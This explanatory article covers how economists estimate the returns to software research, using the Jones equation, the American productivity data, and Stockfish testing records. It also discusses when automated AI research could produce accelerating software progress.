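# Estimating the returns to software research from historical efficiency and input data

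## What the returns to software research are

Software becomes more efficient over time. A current chess engine can match the play of a ten-year-old one on much weaker hardware, and developers can train a language model to a given level of performance with a fraction of the computation that earlier models needed. Research produces these gains, and the amount of research has grown too. The returns to software research, usually written *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

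Suppose a program becomes eight times as efficient over some period while the effort going into it quadruples. Efficiency has doubled three times and effort has doubled twice, so *r* is 3/2. If efficiency had doubled only once, *r* would be 1/2.

Economists worked with this quantity for whole economies, crops and computer chips before anyone estimated it for software. It matters for AI because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI systems. In the simplest model of this feedback loop, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

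### The Jones equation

In the growth models of the early 1990s, of which Paul Romer's (1990) is the best known, technology grew at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Twice the researchers meant twice the growth rate, so a steadily expanding research workforce should have produced ever faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this and proposed a modified rule. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software in this form:

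$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the amount of a resource, usually computation, that the software needs to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen since a starting date. A program that needs one eighth of the computation it needed at that date has *A* = 8. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of *A*. *I* is research input, which can be measured in people, papers, money or tests, or by an index of several of these. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace and adjusts for the units of *I*, and *r* does not depend on it.

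The exponent β measures how much harder proportional improvements become as efficiency rises. If research input stays constant, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β = 0, improvements get no harder, and if λ = 1 as well, the equation reduces to Romer's. If β = 1, the growth rate halves with every doubling, so constant research input yields constant absolute gains.

American corn comes close to that case. Clancy reports in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, that between 1980 and 2008 agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Some critics deny that ideas got harder to find, because a year of research added the same 1.5 bushels at the end as at the start. The disagreement is about what to call the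 pattern. Growth economists use the proportional standard because in their models steady exponential growth in technology produces steady exponential growth in income.

The other exponent, λ (lambda), measures how strongly research input affects the rate of progress at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the rate. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the input.

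Growth economists often write the same rule in another notation. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, sets λ to 1 and assumes that new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to the number of researchers times *A* to the power φ (phi), so β = 1 − φ. A φ between 0 and 1 means past discoveries help later research, but too little to keep proportional growth constant. If the research workforce grows at rate *n*, technology eventually grows at *n*/(1 − φ), or *n*/β.

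### Solving the equation

To see where *r* comes from, multiply both sides of the Jones equation by *A* to the power β:

$$A^{\beta-1}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta I^{\lambda}$$

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the time derivative of A^β/β. Integrating from a starting date, time 0, to a later time *T*, multiplying through by β and moving the starting value to the right gives

$$A(T)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \beta\theta\int_{0}^{T} I^{\lambda}\,dt$$

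A^β behaves like a running total. Each year's research adds an amount that depends only on that year's input, not on how efficient the software already is. The growing difficulty appears when one converts the total back into *A* by raising it to the power 1/β.

If research input grows exponentially, then once the starting value has become negligible, the integral grows in proportion to *I*^λ. *A*^β is then proportional to *I*^λ, so *A* is proportional to *I*^(λ/β). Doubling *I* multiplies *A* by 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings, so *r* = λ/β. Economists call this state, in which efficiency and input both grow at constant rates, balanced growth. In it, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. The opening example's *r* of 3/2 fits λ = 1 with β = 2/3 and λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 equally well.

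People often describe *r* as the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of *cumulative* research input (all the research done so far). This is exactly right in two cases. If λ = 1, the integral is cumulative input, and doubling it (counting the research that produced the starting level) gives 1/β doublings of *A*. If input has always grown exponentially, cumulative input and current input grow at the same rate, so efficiency doubles *r* times per doubling of either.

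Outside those situations the gloss is only approximate, and sometimes far off. If λ and β are both 0.5, then *r* = 1. If research input is also constant from the beginning, cumulative input and *A*^0.5 both grow in proportion to time, so doubling cumulative input quadruples *A*. That is two doublings, where the gloss implies one. They differ because the timing of research input matters when λ is below 1. Four units of input in a single year add 4^0.5 = 2 to *A*^0.5, before multiplying by the constant factor βθ, while one unit a year for four years adds 4.

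The value of *r* also depends on which measure is used for *A*. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the Jones equation wherever exponentially growing input should eventually lead to exponential growth in *A*, and applying that principle to choose between a measured quantity, its logarithm and its exponential. A percentage score on a test is unsuitable because it cannot exceed 100. The principle still allows more than one measure, because if *A* grows exponentially then so does *A* squared, and using *A* squared doubles *r*. A value of *r* is therefore meaningful only when the measure of efficiency is specified.

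### Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity

The expression "returns to research effort" comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which is also the best-known evidence that β is positive. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it, and tracked it over time in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. In almost every case, effort rose and research productivity fell. Doubling the density of a computer chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of their data as in the early 1970s.

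Their researcher counts are mostly converted from spending. Clancy explains that they divide R&D spending by a scientist's wage, so $20 million at a wage of $20,000 counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if half of the money went on equipment. Clancy finds considerable agreement about what the data show, with few exceptions to the pattern. The cause is less clear. Improvements may be intrinsically harder to reach as a technology matures, or the institutions that support research may have become worse at it. A β fitted to historical data combines both effects, and only the first would plausibly carry over to research done by AI systems.

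For the economy as a whole, *A* is total factor productivity, the amount of output that an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β is about 3.1, assuming λ = 1. This makes *r* about 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. Erdil and colleagues re-estimate *r* from the same data and get about 0.25. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two alternatives to the wage series based on college graduates' earnings, partly because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. The alternatives lower β from 3.1 to 2.5 and 2.6, which raises *r* to about 0.4.

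Ideas can be getting harder to find even when *r* is above 1. In the sense of Bloom and colleagues, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but *r* still exceeds 1 as long as β is smaller than λ. For chip density, the appendix gives a β of 0.2, which with λ = 1 means an *r* of 5.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. In log points (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor), density that doubles every two years grows by about 0.35 per year, while an 18-fold rise in researchers between 1971 and 2014 comes to about 0.07 per year. Each doubling took more people than the last, but density still grew about five times as fast as the number of researchers. An *r* above 1 for some kind of software would therefore have a precedent, at least in a technology whose engineers measure progress by a single fast-growing number. For American agriculture, by contrast, β is about 1.5 and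 *r* about 0.65.

### Why *r* = 1 is a threshold

In all these cases people did the research, and the technology they improved did not itself become the research workforce. AI could change that. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues from the research group where they did it, sets out the simplest version. Let AI systems do all the research, and let *A* be the number of human-equivalent research hours that they deliver per unit of computation. Hold the stock of computing hardware fixed at *c*. Research input is then *I* = *cA*, and substituting this into the Jones equation gives

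$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate of *A* changes as *A* rises. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises, and *A* reaches infinity in finite time under the equation. This self-sustaining acceleration, through better software on fixed hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion. If λ and β are equal, *A* grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, so efficiency keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

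The value of *r* determines which of these happens, but not how fast. In this model, each doubling takes 2 to the power β − λ times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, *r* is 1.5 and that factor is 0.79, so the infinite series of doublings would take about five times as long as the first. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is again 1.5, but the factor is 0.87 and the series would take nearly eight times as long as the first doubling. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before. No real system would follow the equation to infinity. In practice, it matters whether successive doublings get shorter and how long that continues.

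In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. They add up the elasticities for every path by which a higher *A* affects the absolute rate of improvement, *dA*/*dt*. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. When the quantity of human research is fixed, the only path is the direct one, with elasticity 1 − β. This exceeds 1 only if β is negative, contrary to what researchers have found in both traditional industries and software. Automated research adds another path, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and those systems do more research. In Epoch AI's simple case, this path contributes λ, so the total becomes 1 − β + λ and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

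The general version helps because the path through capabilities has two links, and their elasticities multiply. Epoch AI's model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research input. If doubling efficiency raised the input by only half a doubling, λ/2 would have to exceed β, and the threshold for *r* would be 2.

Epoch AI points out a more basic simplification in the model, which assumes that only cognitive labour drives progress. Researchers also run experiments, and if better software does not greatly reduce the computation those experiments need, the model overstates the case for acceleration. The model also holds hardware fixed, which understates the case. If the stock of chips keeps growing, research input can grow faster than *A*, and acceleration becomes easier to reach.

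### Kinds of efficiency

The substitution *I* = *cA* works only if *A* is inference efficiency, which concerns the computation needed to run a trained model at a fixed level of performance. If AI researchers need half as much computation to run, the same chips can run twice as many. Much of the historical evidence, however, is not about inference efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues define *A* as training efficiency, which concerns the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. As an illustration, they report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. More efficient training does not by itself allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. A laboratory can use the computation saved to train a more capable model, but how much extra research that yields is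 a further empirical question, which Cunningham and colleagues describe with their two links.

For chess engines, the natural measure is running time, the time or computation a program needs to play at a given strength. Running time works equally well for SAT solvers, which determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and for linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. It is the closest of the historical measures to inference efficiency, although these programs do no research. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers have instead tracked sample efficiency, which is how much experience the system needs to reach a given score. An algorithm that needs little experience can still use a lot of computation on each piece of it.

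Epoch AI's collection of estimates mixes different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision estimate is for training efficiency and the reinforcement learning estimate is for sample efficiency, and Epoch AI warns that neither matches what the simple model requires. An *r* of 1.5 for sample efficiency is a valid finding about reinforcement learning research, but it does not show that AI research is above the threshold.

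Even within one kind, efficiency is rarely a single number. Erdil and colleagues describe it as a latent variable, which researchers infer through a model because they cannot observe it directly, and note that a new method may save more on large problems than on small ones. For example, a basic method for sorting a list of *n* items takes a number of steps that grows with the square of *n*, while a better one takes roughly *n* times the logarithm of *n*. Switching to the better method saves a factor of about 100 on a list of a thousand items and about 50,000 on a list of a million. The research effort behind the better method is the same in both cases, so the estimate of *r* depends on the list length the researcher chose for the comparison.

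## Ways of turning two data series into one estimate

Once a researcher has chosen measures of efficiency and research input and has data on both over some years, estimating *r* is a statistical problem. Erdil and colleagues survey four methods: dividing one growth rate by the other, regression on logarithms, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating. Economists already used the first two, and Erdil and colleagues developed the versions of the other two that they survey. The methods need very different amounts of data, and the choice between them can change the estimate by a factor of three.

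### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-rate ratio needs only the average growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$, and the average growth rate of research input, $g_I$. It follows from the assumption of balanced growth. If *A* grows at a constant rate, the left-hand side of the Jones equation is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. The logarithm of the right-hand side is log θ − β log *A* + λ log *I*. Since this does not change over time, its derivative is zero:

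$$\lambda g_I - \beta g_A = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

Anyone can still calculate the ratio when growth is not balanced, but it no longer equals *r*. Let *h* be the proportional rate at which $g_A$ itself is changing. The same differentiation then gives

$$\frac{g_A}{g_I} = r - \frac{h}{\beta g_I}$$

When progress is slowing down, *h* is negative and the ratio is too high. When progress is speeding up, the ratio is too low.

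A small λ makes this error last longer. If input grows steadily, the gap between the actual growth rate and the balanced one closes at a rate of roughly λ$g_I$ per year. Take a field where the true *r* is 1, input grows by 0.2 log points per year, and efficiency starts out growing at 0.6, three times the balanced rate. Over the first ten years, the ratio is 1.5 if λ is 1 and 2.3 if λ is 0.2. Erdil and colleagues prove that the error disappears as λ becomes very large, provided input rises continuously, because the latest and largest input then outweighs all earlier input and efficiency tracks current input. This result helps little if duplicated work keeps λ below 1. For the chess engine Stockfish, the ratio is almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate.

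Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, use the growth-rate ratio for one of their estimates for language models. The ratio assumes a constant rate of software progress, but they consider the evidence for this quite weak and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. If the Jones equation held throughout, a ratio taken during such an acceleration would understate *r*.

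Bloom and colleagues used a variant that allows the growth rate to change but requires a value for λ, which they set to 1. With λ = 1, dividing the Jones equation by research input shows that research productivity equals θ*A*^−β. So β is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the rate at which *A* grows. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for computer chips fell by 7% a year while chip density grew by 35%, which gives their β of 0.2. For the whole economy the figures were about 5% and 1.5%, so β was more than 3.

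Erdil and colleagues advise against this variant. The formula requires growth rates and inputs at an instant, but instantaneous values are too noisy to use, so Bloom and colleagues averaged them over about a decade. This biases the American figure by only a few percent, but the bias can be larger elsewhere. Researchers can avoid it by solving the exact equation for β numerically.

A more basic weakness of the growth-rate ratio is that it can be calculated for any two growing series, even if they are unrelated. It does not test whether research input affects efficiency, and it gives no margin of error.

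### Regression on logarithms

Taking logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation turns it into a sum, which ordinary linear regression can handle. For a period of length Δ*t* the approximation is

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{\Delta t}\log\frac{A_{t+\Delta t}}{A_t}\right) \approx \log\theta - \beta\log A_t + \lambda\log\bar{I}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the growth rate during the period, $\bar{I}_t$ is average research input, and ε is random error. The regression estimates log θ, β and λ by minimizing the sum of squared errors. In effect, it measures how much faster progress was in periods when input was unusually high for the level of efficiency already reached.

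Estimating three unknowns requires at least three periods, and estimating the size of the noise requires at least a fourth. Useful estimates require many more. The periods also have to be short, because the approximation treats input as nearly constant within each one.

The method fails when efficiency stalls or falls, because it takes the logarithm of the growth rate, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, for example, so Erdil and colleagues could not use the regression for that period. A researcher can merge bad years with good ones until every period shows growth, but input then varies more within each period and the approximation gets worse. Very slow growth is also a problem. On a logarithmic scale, 0.1% growth is as far below 1% as 10% is above it, so a single year of near-zero growth can skew the whole fit.

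### Why β and λ are harder to estimate than *r*

Suppose efficiency has grown by exactly 0.3 log points every year and research input by 0.2. The Jones equation fits this record perfectly with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, but also with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, or λ = 3 and β = 2, once θ is adjusted. In each case the rising input offsets the rising difficulty, and the predicted growth rate is 0.3 every year. The record is therefore enough to determine the ratio *r* = λ/β, which is 1.5, but not either exponent separately.

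Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It is at its worst when both series grow exponentially, which is exactly the condition under which the growth-rate ratio works best. Real series wobble around their trends, and the wobbles contain some information. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much. If log *A* and log *I* have a correlation of ρ, then for the purpose of separating β from λ, a sample of *n* observations is worth only

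$$n_{\text{effective}} = n\,(1-\rho^2)$$

The factor 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two explanatory variables in a regression, multiplies *n* in the denominator of the formula for the standard errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the effective sample to 75% of its actual size, 0.9 reduces it to 19%, and 0.99 to 2%. A more sophisticated method does not solve this problem. An episode in which the two series stop moving together, such as a sudden cut in funding, would help.

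This does not matter for the threshold at *r* = 1, but the immediate effect of a surge in research depends on λ. A tenfold increase in input multiplies the pace of progress by 10 if λ is 1, and by 5.6 if λ is 3/4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which projects how AI researchers would affect technological progress, uses λ = 3/4 with β = 2.4, whereas Bloom and colleagues had λ = 1 with β = 3.1. In both cases *r* is a little over 0.3, so the implied long-run trends are nearly the same, but the predicted effects of a sudden multiplication of the research workforce differ.

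### Maximum likelihood

The Jones equation leaves no room for luck, whereas real records are full of it. Erdil and colleagues therefore add randomness to the equation itself. With *u* as shorthand for *I*^λ/*A*^β, the version without sudden jumps is

$$\frac{dA}{A} = \theta u\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{u}\,dW$$

The first term on the right is the original equation. In the second, *dW* is a small random step, equally likely to be up or down, and σ sets the size of these steps. The second term has a square root because the model treats more research input as if it made time pass faster. If *I*^λ quadruples, a month of research brings as much expected progress as four months did before. The random scatter over four months is only twice that over one month, because good and bad luck partly cancel, so the noise term only doubles.

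Given trial values for the constants, this equation assigns a probability density to each observed step from one value of *A* to the next. Multiplying the densities for all the steps gives the likelihood of the whole record. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the constants that maximize this likelihood. Unlike the regression, the method can handle years in which efficiency fell, and it allows a direct test of whether λ differs from zero.

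Fitting a model with explicit noise requires a lot of data, ideally at short intervals, and a correct description of the noise, which is the harder requirement. The model can assume that each unit of research has its own luck, or that everything researchers do at a given moment shares the same luck. These assumptions differ only in how the noise scales with input, yet Erdil and colleagues found that the choice substantially affects the estimates of β, λ and *r*. The estimates can also be biased if a single new idea produces a sudden leap but the noise model allows only small steps. There is little theoretical basis for choosing a noise model, so the choice has to be based on the data.

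### Bayesian updating

Most kinds of software have no long record, only an average growth rate such as "efficiency doubled every two years for two decades". One growth rate cannot determine three or four constants. Bayesian updating deals with this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution for what someone would believe about the constants before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution they should believe afterwards. Erdil and colleagues compute the posterior by drawing many random samples, because the rescaling has no convenient formula.

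The result is a range of values for *r*, even from a single observation. Erdil and colleagues applied the method to computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. They recommend broad priors, partly to avoid counting evidence twice. Someone who already knows roughly how fast a field has progressed may build this into the prior and then update on the same fact.

The prior strongly affects the result when there is only one observation, but with plenty of data it stops mattering and the result approaches the maximum likelihood estimate. Nobody can check whether the model fits using a single observation, because any model with adjustable constants can match one number. The published ranges are therefore too narrow in one sense, since they are calculated as if the Jones equation and the input measure were correct. Erdil and colleagues still prefer the method to the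 growth-rate ratio, which depends on the same model and gives no range.

### The American productivity data

Bloom and colleagues' record of the American economy is a good test of these methods because it is long and its correlation is extreme. It has 67 yearly values of total factor productivity and research input, from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and input by 5.15%, a growth-rate ratio of 0.27.

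The correlation between the two series is 0.974. Its square is 0.949, which leaves 0.051 of the variation in each series unexplained by the other. For separating β from λ, the 67 values are therefore about as informative as 67 × 0.051, or about 3, uncorrelated values. Erdil and colleagues fitted the noisy Jones equation, without jumps, by maximum likelihood. They estimated β at 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51, and λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so λ could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 3.

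The ratio of the two estimates, *r*, is 0.245. Repeating the fit on 100 artificial data sets (bootstrapping) gave a standard error of 17.4, but that number means little because a ratio can become enormous when its denominator is near zero. In 6 of the 100 runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those runs, the median *r* is 0.251 and the standard error is 0.056. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 is little more than one standard error away, so the two results are compatible, and both are far below 1.

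The simple ratio of 0.27 also does well here. If λ is near 1 and input grows by about 5% a year, any departure from balanced growth shrinks by about 5% a year, so little of a 1948 departure would have remained by 2014.

The estimate of *r* is meaningful only if the input measure affects productivity. Erdil and colleagues tested this by comparing their fit with one in which λ is fixed at zero, so that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. The version with researchers fits better, but an improvement that large would occur by chance 13% of the time if researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). The bootstrap p-value is about 0.06. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

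Bloom and colleagues infer from a steep rise in research input, without a similar rise in productivity growth, that ideas are getting harder to find. That inference is valid only if the measured input drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the large β and the low *r* should both be reliable if λ is well above zero, but that a reader who doubts this about λ has little reason to trust either. They add that the weak result strengthens an earlier criticism by Alexey Guzey and others that the findings depend on the choice of input measure.

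The sample is worth only three observations, and with a standard error of 0.82, the test would usually fail to distinguish λ from zero even if its true value were 1. The lack of a significant result is therefore little evidence that research does nothing for productivity. Most people have reasons outside this data set to believe that research produces technology, and given that belief, the case for a positive β is largely intact. It remains unclear whether this count of researchers captures the right research.

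Bloom and colleagues compare several measures of research effort in their appendix. The number of full-time researchers in the United States follows their main series closely, and the number in all OECD countries has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. Research productivity falls by as much or more with the broader counts, so the finding does not depend on one odd series. But all of these measures climb steadily along with productivity, so switching between them does little to separate λ from β.

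Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, also object to the timing. They accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors, but deny that this shows researchers are achieving less. Bloom and colleagues mostly divide a year's productivity growth by the same year's researchers, although they lagged research spending by five years for productivity in semiconductor manufacturing. Alston and Pardey argue that research instead adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity over many years and also wears out.

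How much this matters depends on the method. A fixed delay does not change the growth rate of an exponentially growing series, so it does not affect the growth-rate ratio. Under balanced growth, steady depreciation of knowledge does not affect the ratio either. Regression and maximum likelihood are more sensitive because their information about λ comes from matching fluctuations in input to fluctuations in progress. If the effects arrive ten years late, these methods match the wrong years.

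### Reverse causation

All four methods assume that research input does not depend on how the research is going. But when a field looks promising, students move into it and funders expand their budgets, so high input and fast progress occur together even if the extra effort achieves little. The estimate of λ is then too high. If organisations instead add people to a problem because progress has stalled, high input coincides with slow progress and the estimate is too low. Erdil and colleagues do not correct for this and do not know which way it biases their results.

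Economists usually handle such problems with an instrumental variable, which changes research input but affects the rate of progress only through that input. They first isolate the variation in input that the instrument explains, then check whether progress responds to it. This excludes variation caused by other factors that attracted researchers to the field.

Good instruments are rare because the second condition is so strict. Demand for better chips, to which Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of chip research, fails it because demand soared partly as a result of past improvements in chips. A late delivery of hardware to an AI laboratory would be a more convincing instrument, since it cuts the computation available for experiments whatever the state of the research. Researchers would need detailed records from inside the companies to use such accidents. Chan, Winter and colleagues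 (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urge governments to consider requiring companies to provide some of this information, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and was clearly more plausible than assuming that input does not respond to progress. They consider this a serious problem mainly for chess, where the effect of input was statistically significant (p = 0.004) and a correction could overturn that result. The American estimate is already too noisy, and an instrument would be unlikely to improve it because instruments usually add noise.

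A third factor can also drive both series. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex algorithms. If cheap computation both draws people into a field and makes their ideas work better, a model that counts only people attributes to them some of the progress that came from the machines.

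Ho and Whitfill propose avoiding these problems with an experiment that allocates computing budgets to researchers at random and measures how much each group improves the software. Because the allocation is random, neither the promise of a research direction nor any outside trend can explain the difference between groups. A similar trial could vary the number of researchers instead of the amount of computation. The main obstacle is scale, because an improvement that works in a small training run may not work in a very large one, and only a few organisations have enough computation to find out.

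## Chess engines: an estimate from a daily record

Maximum likelihood needs frequent measurements of both efficiency and research input, and few software projects have them. The main exception is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that volunteers develop. Its developers regularly measure how well new versions play, and anyone can read the logs of the tests they run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues used these two records, covering 2013 to 2024, to estimate *r* at 0.825. They trust this estimate more than their others for software.

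### From playing strength to efficiency

The developers measure strength in Elo points, the chess rating system. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The developers rate a new version by playing it against an old one many thousands of times. The Chess Programming Wiki describes tests from August 2020 that used 40,000 games at what the developers call the long time control, 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. A match of that size measures the difference in strength to within about two points. Erdil and colleagues assembled 255 efficiency values from such tests, roughly one every two weeks.

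Elo points are not yet a measure of efficiency. To convert them, Erdil and colleagues asked how much faster the old version would have to run to play as well as the new one. If the new version is stronger by Δ*E* points, they take the efficiency gain to be

$$\frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta E}{142.987}\right)$$

A gain of 100 Elo therefore counts as a factor of exp(0.70), or almost exactly 2. The constant comes from an experiment reported on the developers' wiki page *Useful data*, in which speeding up the program by 1% added 1.43 Elo at the long time control. A 1% speedup raises the natural log of speed by about 0.01, so an increase of 1 in log speed corresponds to about 143 Elo. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended this conversion to Erdil and colleagues.

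### Counting tests

Erdil and colleagues measured research input as the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform, averaged over the previous 30 days. A developer submits a modified version of the program, and volunteers' computers play it against the current one. If the results are good enough, the project adopts the change. Most improvements are so small that only very long matches can detect them. According to *Useful data*, a change that makes the program 0.24% faster has an even chance of passing at the short time control, which is 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move.

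These games take a lot of donated computation. When Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, the developers reported that Fishtest could run on tens of thousands of processor cores, and they were still asking users for spare computer time when they announced Stockfish 18 in 2026. The number of tests rises when more people submit ideas, but also when the same people have more machines to test variants on. The estimate of *r* is therefore a return to ideas and computation together, not the return to hiring more programmers.

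Counting tests also gives each one equal weight. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games, so the average test may have used more computation as the easy improvements ran out. If so, the test count understates the growth in input, and the return per unit of computation is lower than 0.825.

The count excludes research done elsewhere. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and in the Stockfish 17 announcement its developers describe data from Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine project, as essential for training it. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty of deciding whom to count. One could defend counting only the people working on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

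### The fitted values

Erdil and colleagues fitted the noisy Jones equation by maximum likelihood, with bootstrapped standard errors.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by 28% |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate by 31% |
| *r* | 0.825 | 0.15 | Each doubling of tests eventually raises efficiency by 77% |

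Unlike the American productivity data, this record lets us estimate β and λ separately. The number of daily tests fluctuated widely while efficiency kept rising, so the two series are much less correlated. The low λ means extra testing at any one time has strongly diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in tests would speed up progress about 2.5 times.

The data also provide some evidence that testing matters at all. Comparing the model with one that fixes λ at zero gives p = 0.004, whereas the same comparison was inconclusive for American productivity. This inference assumes that volunteers do not donate more computer time when progress is going well.

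Erdil and colleagues also cross-validated both versions of the model by fitting them to the first 80% of the record and comparing how well each predicted the rest. The version with a free λ had a natural log-likelihood 2.79 nats higher, which means it made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version without research input did. This advantage is real but slight for some 50 observations, and they think it plausible that extra control variables or a different specification could overturn the finding.

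The estimate of *r* is a little more than one standard error below 1. If the model and both measures are right and the estimate's error is normally distributed, there is about a 12% chance that the true value is above 1.

### The jump in 2020

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions and can be updated with little computation after each move. It first appeared in Stockfish 12, released a month later. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, reports that Stockfish 12 gained roughly 130 Elo, whereas each of the three previous releases had gained 45 to 50. Under the conversion formula, 130 Elo is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, which would have taken about 20 months at the average pace of the whole record.

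Noise that allows only small steps would bias the fit here, so Erdil and colleagues used *stable* distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution but also allows occasional very large steps. The noise is normal when the parameter α is 2, and extreme steps become more likely as α falls. They also set the skewness to its maximum, so that the large steps go upwards.

The fit can then attribute the jump from NNUE mostly to rare good luck rather than to the number of tests that month. Even so, simulations of the fitted model seldom produce a jump as large as the real one. Erdil and colleagues also chose their cross-validation split so that the jump fell in the first 80% of the data. When it fell in the remaining 20%, both versions had an α close to 2, and the comparison depended mainly on which had the slightly lower α.

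One such event in eleven years is very little evidence of how often breakthroughs occur. If a typical decade of engine research brought two of them, or none, efficiency would grow at quite a different average rate for the same number of tests.

### Why the growth-rate ratio gives 2.4

Over the whole period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. The growth-rate ratio is therefore 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, and it would put chess far above the threshold at 1. (These percentages are best read as log points. A rate of 0.55 log points corresponds to 79 Elo a year, and the developers reported about 80 a year for the five years up to Stockfish 14, released in 2021.)

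The ratio equals *r* only under balanced growth, and according to the fit Stockfish was far from it. With *r* at 0.825, tests growing by 0.23 log points a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 0.19 log points a year (0.825 × 0.23). Efficiency would then double every 3.7 years, but it actually doubled every 15 months. Sustaining the historical pace indefinitely would require the number of tests to grow by 0.67 log points a year, nearly doubling annually.

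For over a decade, efficiency grew almost three times as fast as its inputs could sustain. In the Jones equation, this happens when a project starts with many easy improvements still available. If tests grew steadily and luck played no part, then with the fitted exponents, average growth of 0.55 log points a year over eleven years requires about 1.4 in the first year and 0.3 in the last. Because λ is small, the gap to the balanced rate closes by only 9% a year, so about 40% of it remains after ten years.

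Later releases seem to support this. The fitted path implies a gain of about 41 Elo a year by 2024. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo in the 14 months after Stockfish 15, or roughly 42 a year, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 in the 17 months after Stockfish 17, or roughly 33 a year. Gains slowed even more in ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026). At its long time control, Stockfish rose by 105 points between versions 11 and 12, and by only 139 over the next five years. However, all of these figures are in Elo, and the slowdown may have another explanation.

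### Whether an Elo point is worth the same throughout

The conversion formula uses one constant for the whole record. The experiment behind it measured small speed-ups, and *Useful data* recommends the figure of 1.43 Elo per 1% only for speed-ups below about 5%. The same page includes several matches that can be used to test the formula on larger speed-ups. The last column of the table shows what *r* would be if the discrepancy between the formula and the match results applied equally to the entire record. Multiplying log *A* by a constant factor multiplies *r* by the same factor and leaves λ unchanged.

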